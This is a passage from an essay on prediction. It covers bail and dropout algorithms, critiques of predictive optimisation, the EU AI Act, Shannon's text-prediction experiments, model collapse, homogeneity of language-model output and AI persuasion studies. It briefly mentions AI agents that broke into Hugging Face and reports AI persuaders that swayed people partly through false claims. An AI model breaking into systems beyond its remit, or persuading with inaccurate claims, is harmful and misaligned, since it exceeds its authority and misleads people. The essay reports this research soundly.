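If help raises any of these pupils' chances by 5 percentage points, helping 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates, and the first model's extra accuracy gains nothing. This assumes the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The simpler model also overlooks pupils who are struggling in good schools. But it points towards remedies such as smaller classes, which a school can't give to one pupil at a time, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Ashby's law suggests that finer scores may add so little because a school with only two or three kinds of help to offer can't make much use of them.

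### The case for prediction

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records from New York City to ask whether an algorithm could predict this better. Their problem was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, just as a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

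The researchers solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who saw similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can treat the ten whom the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to about 42% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The researchers found similar results in national data. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, and concluded that judges were responding to noise as if it were signal.

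Judges don't have to follow an algorithm. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a risk score when deciding bail, but the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges drifted back towards their old habits. The economist Alex Albright, who also studied bail in Kentucky, found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases, probably because it gave them some protection from blame if a release went badly. A better forecast may therefore change decisions very little, or change them for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

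### The case against

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to the whole practice in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). By predictive optimisation they mean using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person accordingly. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications, and found that seven objections applied to all of them:

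- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because the decision itself can change what happens.
- The data record a stand-in for what people really care about.
- The people a system scores differ from those it learned from.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning.
- A system may work worse for some groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully correct this.
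- A proper right of appeal takes time and money, which uses up the savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that developers should have to justify a system that uses predictions about people to make decisions about them before anyone uses it. Wisconsin's dropout risk scores ranked pupils quite well but may not have helped them. This evidence supports the paper's objection that good predictions may not lead to good decisions more than its objection that social outcomes can't be predicted accurately.

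The usual reply is that human judgement must pass the same test. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, says that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day. He adds that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argued in 2022 that in social services, the alternative to an algorithm is often an older set of rules rather than a thoughtful official. For example, a housing office might give priority to anyone below a certain income, a rule that also ignores most of what matters about a person.

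This reply works against the objections about error and inequality, because judges also make errors and treat groups unequally. It is weaker where an institution has an option that doesn't require predictions about individuals. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates in New York City by about a fifth. They studied people with summonses for minor offences, so the result isn't directly comparable with the bail study's. But it shows that a court can get more people to turn up without predicting who will miss their date.

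The reply also doesn't address Weizenbaum's point that a defendant is entitled to reasons from someone who will take responsibility for them. If a judge gives bad reasons, a lawyer can challenge them on appeal.

### Who chooses the goal?

The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks the main issue is who chooses what AI systems maximize, not how accurate they are. He defines artificial intelligence as "the construction of systems for automated decision-making to maximize some measurable reward" (quoted in Stone Center, 2025). In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build such systems chooses the reward, and that this choice should be under democratic control instead. In a review, Autor (2026) calls Kasy's view that the basic conflicts over AI are among people with different interests "almost self-evidently correct".

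Kasy's argument is close to Wiener's reply to Dubarle, that the danger lay in the people who would use a governing machine. For example, a lender's score trained to maximise profit may favour applicants who pay late and run up fees over those who repay promptly. Making the score more accurate would only serve that goal better.

Kasy's account fits some cases less well. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so that incident wasn't simply a conflict between people. Democratic control may also not be enough. Wisconsin's voters elect the head of the education department that ran the warning system, but an election every four years gives pupils no say in what the system predicts or how their schools use it.

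### What the law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The article allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

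The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, so the ban applies however accurate the system is. Police may still use a system that predicts where burglaries will happen, as long as it doesn't profile individuals. Credit scoring is also legal, though the Act classes it as high-risk and imposes duties on those who supply or use it.

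In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a "homicide prediction project" at Britain's Ministry of Justice. Statewatch said the project used police records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims of crime and others with no conviction. The ministry said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the project was purely research into whether it could better assess the risk of serious violence by people on probation. By then it had renamed the project "sharing data to improve risk assessment".

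An example with invented figures shows why such a tool could be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 100 people out of 100,000 will kill someone, and that a model identifies 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others. That would be far more accurate than anything in the Fragile Families Challenge, yet only about one in 57 of the 5,085 people flagged would be a future killer. If probation officers only offered the people flagged more support, the mistakes might do little harm. If the officers sent them all back to prison, 4,995 people would be locked up for murders they were never going to commit.

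The European ban might not stop a tool like this. A past conviction is a fact about something a person did, so a government could argue that its forecast wasn't based "solely" on profiling. Statewatch could answer that an old conviction for theft isn't directly linked to a murder that nobody has planned.

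## Do systems trained to predict text revive the old worries?

A risk score predicts one outcome, such as whether a pupil will graduate, while a language model predicts the next piece of a text on any subject. Claude Shannon gave people almost the same text-prediction task 75 years ago.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured how well a person can guess English text one letter at a time. He chose a passage the guesser had never seen and asked for the first letter. After a wrong guess he supplied the right letter, and the guesser went on to the next. Spaces counted as a 27th symbol. In a passage beginning "The room was not very light", the guesser got 89 of 129 symbols right. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

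In another version of Shannon's experiment, the guesser kept trying until each letter was right. A guesser who can't see any of the earlier text does best to guess a space, which is right 18% of the time. Shannon's guesser, who could see the previous 100 letters, was right on the first try 80 times out of 100.

Shannon used the number of guesses to set limits on the entropy of English. The guesses give only a range, because texts with different entropies can produce the same guessing record. In a simplified example, suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. If every letter was an 80–20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits a letter. If 60% of the letters were certain and the others were even choices between two, it is only 0.4 bits. With 100 letters known, Shannon's range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits a letter, compared with about 4.8 if all 27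 symbols were equally likely. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, re-estimated the entropy with online workers because Shannon's figure of 1.3 bits rested on a single guesser.

### What next-word training rewards

Developers train a language model on the same task with an enormous amount of text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of one. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, the penalty is −log₂ *p* bits, as in Wiener's measure of information. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits for a probability of 1%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty.

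This rule penalizes overconfidence. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" 70% of the time. A model that gives "tea" 70% and the alternative 30% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that gives "tea" 90% has an average loss of 1.10. Even the best model has an average loss of 0.88 bits, because training can't remove the uncertainty in the language itself, just as a record of past tosses can't remove the uncertainty about the biased coin's next toss.

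Developers then usually train the model on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Many also reward it for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The model still produces one piece of text at a time, but its output is no longer simply a prediction of what somebody would have written.

These systems produce text by predicting the next word, and people sometimes dismiss them for that reason, but how a model produces text doesn't settle what it can do. To predict what follows "347 × 286 =" reliably, a model needs some way of getting 99,242. Samuel's draughts program only added up weighted terms, and it beat Samuel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also acted by producing text, some of it commands to computers. But we can't infer from good predictions that a model understands what it writes, because it can reduce its prediction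 errors a good deal by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases. Finding out whether a model can do a task requires testing it on that task.

### Learning from its own output

Wiener held that the more probable a message is, the less information it gives, and he criticized clichés for this reason. A model trained on text full of clichés learns to give them high probabilities, and the method developers use to select words from its predictions can make the output even less varied.

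Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor for time and assigns a probability of 60% to a river, 25% to a thief, 10% to a fire and 5% to a glacier. (Real models choose pieces of words rather than whole comparisons.) Under one common setting, the software keeps the most likely options until they add up to at least 90% and drops the rest. This removes the glacier and lowers the entropy of the answer from 1.49 bits to 1.27. If another model learns only from these answers, its training data will not include the glacier.

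*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that training models indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects, because the rare parts of the original material disappear. The paper calls this model collapse and shows that it can happen in language models and other generative models.

Chance can cause the same loss even if the software drops nothing. If 1% of texts contain some phrase, and each new model learns from 100 texts written by the last one, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains it. If none does, the phrase can't come back. With 1,000 texts, the chance of losing it in one round is only about 1 in 23,000, but there may be many rounds, and the risk adds up.

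This reasoning assumes that developers throw the original texts away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that keeping the real data and adding the model's output to it prevented collapse. The lost phrase is still in the original texts, so each new model can learn it again. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that adding new real data in each round also prevents collapse. Keeping the originals may not remove all the damage, however. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on real data plus too much accumulated output can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. The 2024 finding of collapse shows the risk of one way of training, so it is a poor basis for predictions about models in general.

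Wiener held that no operation on a message can, on average, add information. This applies quite directly to language models, whose output can't contain more information about human writing than their training data did. But people who choose which outputs to keep can add some, because their judgement comes from outside the model and its training data.

### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models give the same answers to questions that have no single right one. They asked more than 70 models 100 such questions, 50 times each. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers, which they used to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between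 different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Their best-known example was a metaphor about time, for which they saw two clusters of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant comparison and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a weaver in 13.6% and a glacier in 2.9%. By Wiener's measure, learning that an answer mentions a river gives 0.31 bits of information, while learning that it mentions a glacier gives 5.1. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example made the problem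 look worse than it was for most of the others.

Their more serious criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those of answers to unrelated questions, which are close to 0.1. Two answers to the same question share a subject and a style even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

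The original study also did not measure how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from online workers but gave up after a small pilot because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do compare models with people, though on other tasks. They gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork or naming ten unrelated words. Each model's answers were at least as original as a typical person's, but the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. This held among only seven models, each from a different developer. They also checked their results against answers that people had given in person before language models were common. Lists of words are a narrow test of writing, but they make it easier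 to separate an answer's content from its phrasing.

The trend is mixed in newer models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures, using a scale where 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model. The models scored 0.905 for overall meaning but only 0.341 for one measure of shared wording. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. A person who always uses one model may therefore see less variety than before.

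Asking for something unusual helps a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, but the number of different ideas hardly changed.

Some of this sameness carries over into what people write. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which writers helped by a language model wrote more creative stories than people working alone, but their stories were also more alike. This only partly resembles Wiener's worry about uniformity, because people who write similar stories may still react differently to a ruler's threats.

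These researchers draw directly on information theory. Jiang and colleagues used Shannon's entropy to measure how far 25 people disagreed about an answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues used it to judge how many comparisons were effectively being made. Their work relates to Wiener's fears about society only by analogy, because they were testing claims about models rather than about Wiener.

### Imitating a public

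A model that has learned to continue texts can also continue the record of a person's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained an existing language model on 160 psychology experiments written out in words, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, generally predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' own models did.

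*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't may look the same if we judge them only by their outputs. These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they do much less to protect the people whose behaviour it predicts, since an advertiser who wants to know what customers will choose may not care how they think.

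A better reason for doubt is that an experiment gives everyone the same instructions and a short list of options, while voters and customers rarely have either.

Other researchers ask a language model to answer surveys as if it were a particular person. This is a cheaper way to do what Simulmatics did with its voter types. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The simulated people matched the real people's answers to a standard survey 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her own answers, the model gets about 68% of them right. Much of this success must come from the interviews, so it doesn't show that a model could do as well with people who hadn't been interviewed.

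Given less information, models tend to simulate people who are too alike. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models answering as people from different cultures with real respondents. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another but only 0.47 with people's, so a pollster could not confirm that a model matches real people by checking it against another model. People's answers were also more varied in nearly every case, and the difference in variety was largest for Americans.

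Variety matters even if the average is right. Suppose half a town rates a new road at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8 (an invented example). If a model's simulated residents all answer 5, their average is correct, but their answers don't show that the town is divided.

Models don't always produce less variety than people. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used words more evenly than any model when completing sentences, but one version of Google's Gemini used them more evenly than people in word association. Better settings may therefore reduce the problem. They won't remove Wiener's difficulty with changing conditions, because a simulated public draws on what people wrote or said before the event it is used to predict.

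### Changing people's minds

A forecast of people's opinions gives more power to someone who can also change those opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

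The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
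| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been speed. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models kept missing the requested length, so the researchers needed feedback to enforce it. Each day they compared the average length so far with the target and changed the next day's instructions to make up the difference.

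The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. This is worrying for public debate, but Dubarle imagined a different kind of control, in which a ruler steers people by predicting their behavior. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. One study found that tailored messages worked significantly better, while a larger one, also led by Hackenburg, found only small effects.

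In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. AI can therefore change behaviour as well as stated opinions, at least when the stakes are small.

Most of the effect didn't last. The researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

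The study therefore shows that AI can persuade paid volunteers in a text conversation better than skilled strangers can, but not that anyone can steer a country's opinion. If a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and each of them moved by a lasting 1.9 points, the average across all voters would move by less than a tenth of a point. Many people already talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might add up to a larger shift, but nobody tested this in these experiments. Friends, or people talking in person, might also do better against AI than strangers typing messages.

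Hackenburg and colleagues expect that persuasive AI could strengthen whoever can best afford it, though cheap access might also help small charities and local campaigners. This resembles Wiener's fear about who would use Dubarle's machine, though they don't make the connection themselves. They also point out that even if every campaign could use the same model, the company that built it could still decide which positions the model would argue for.
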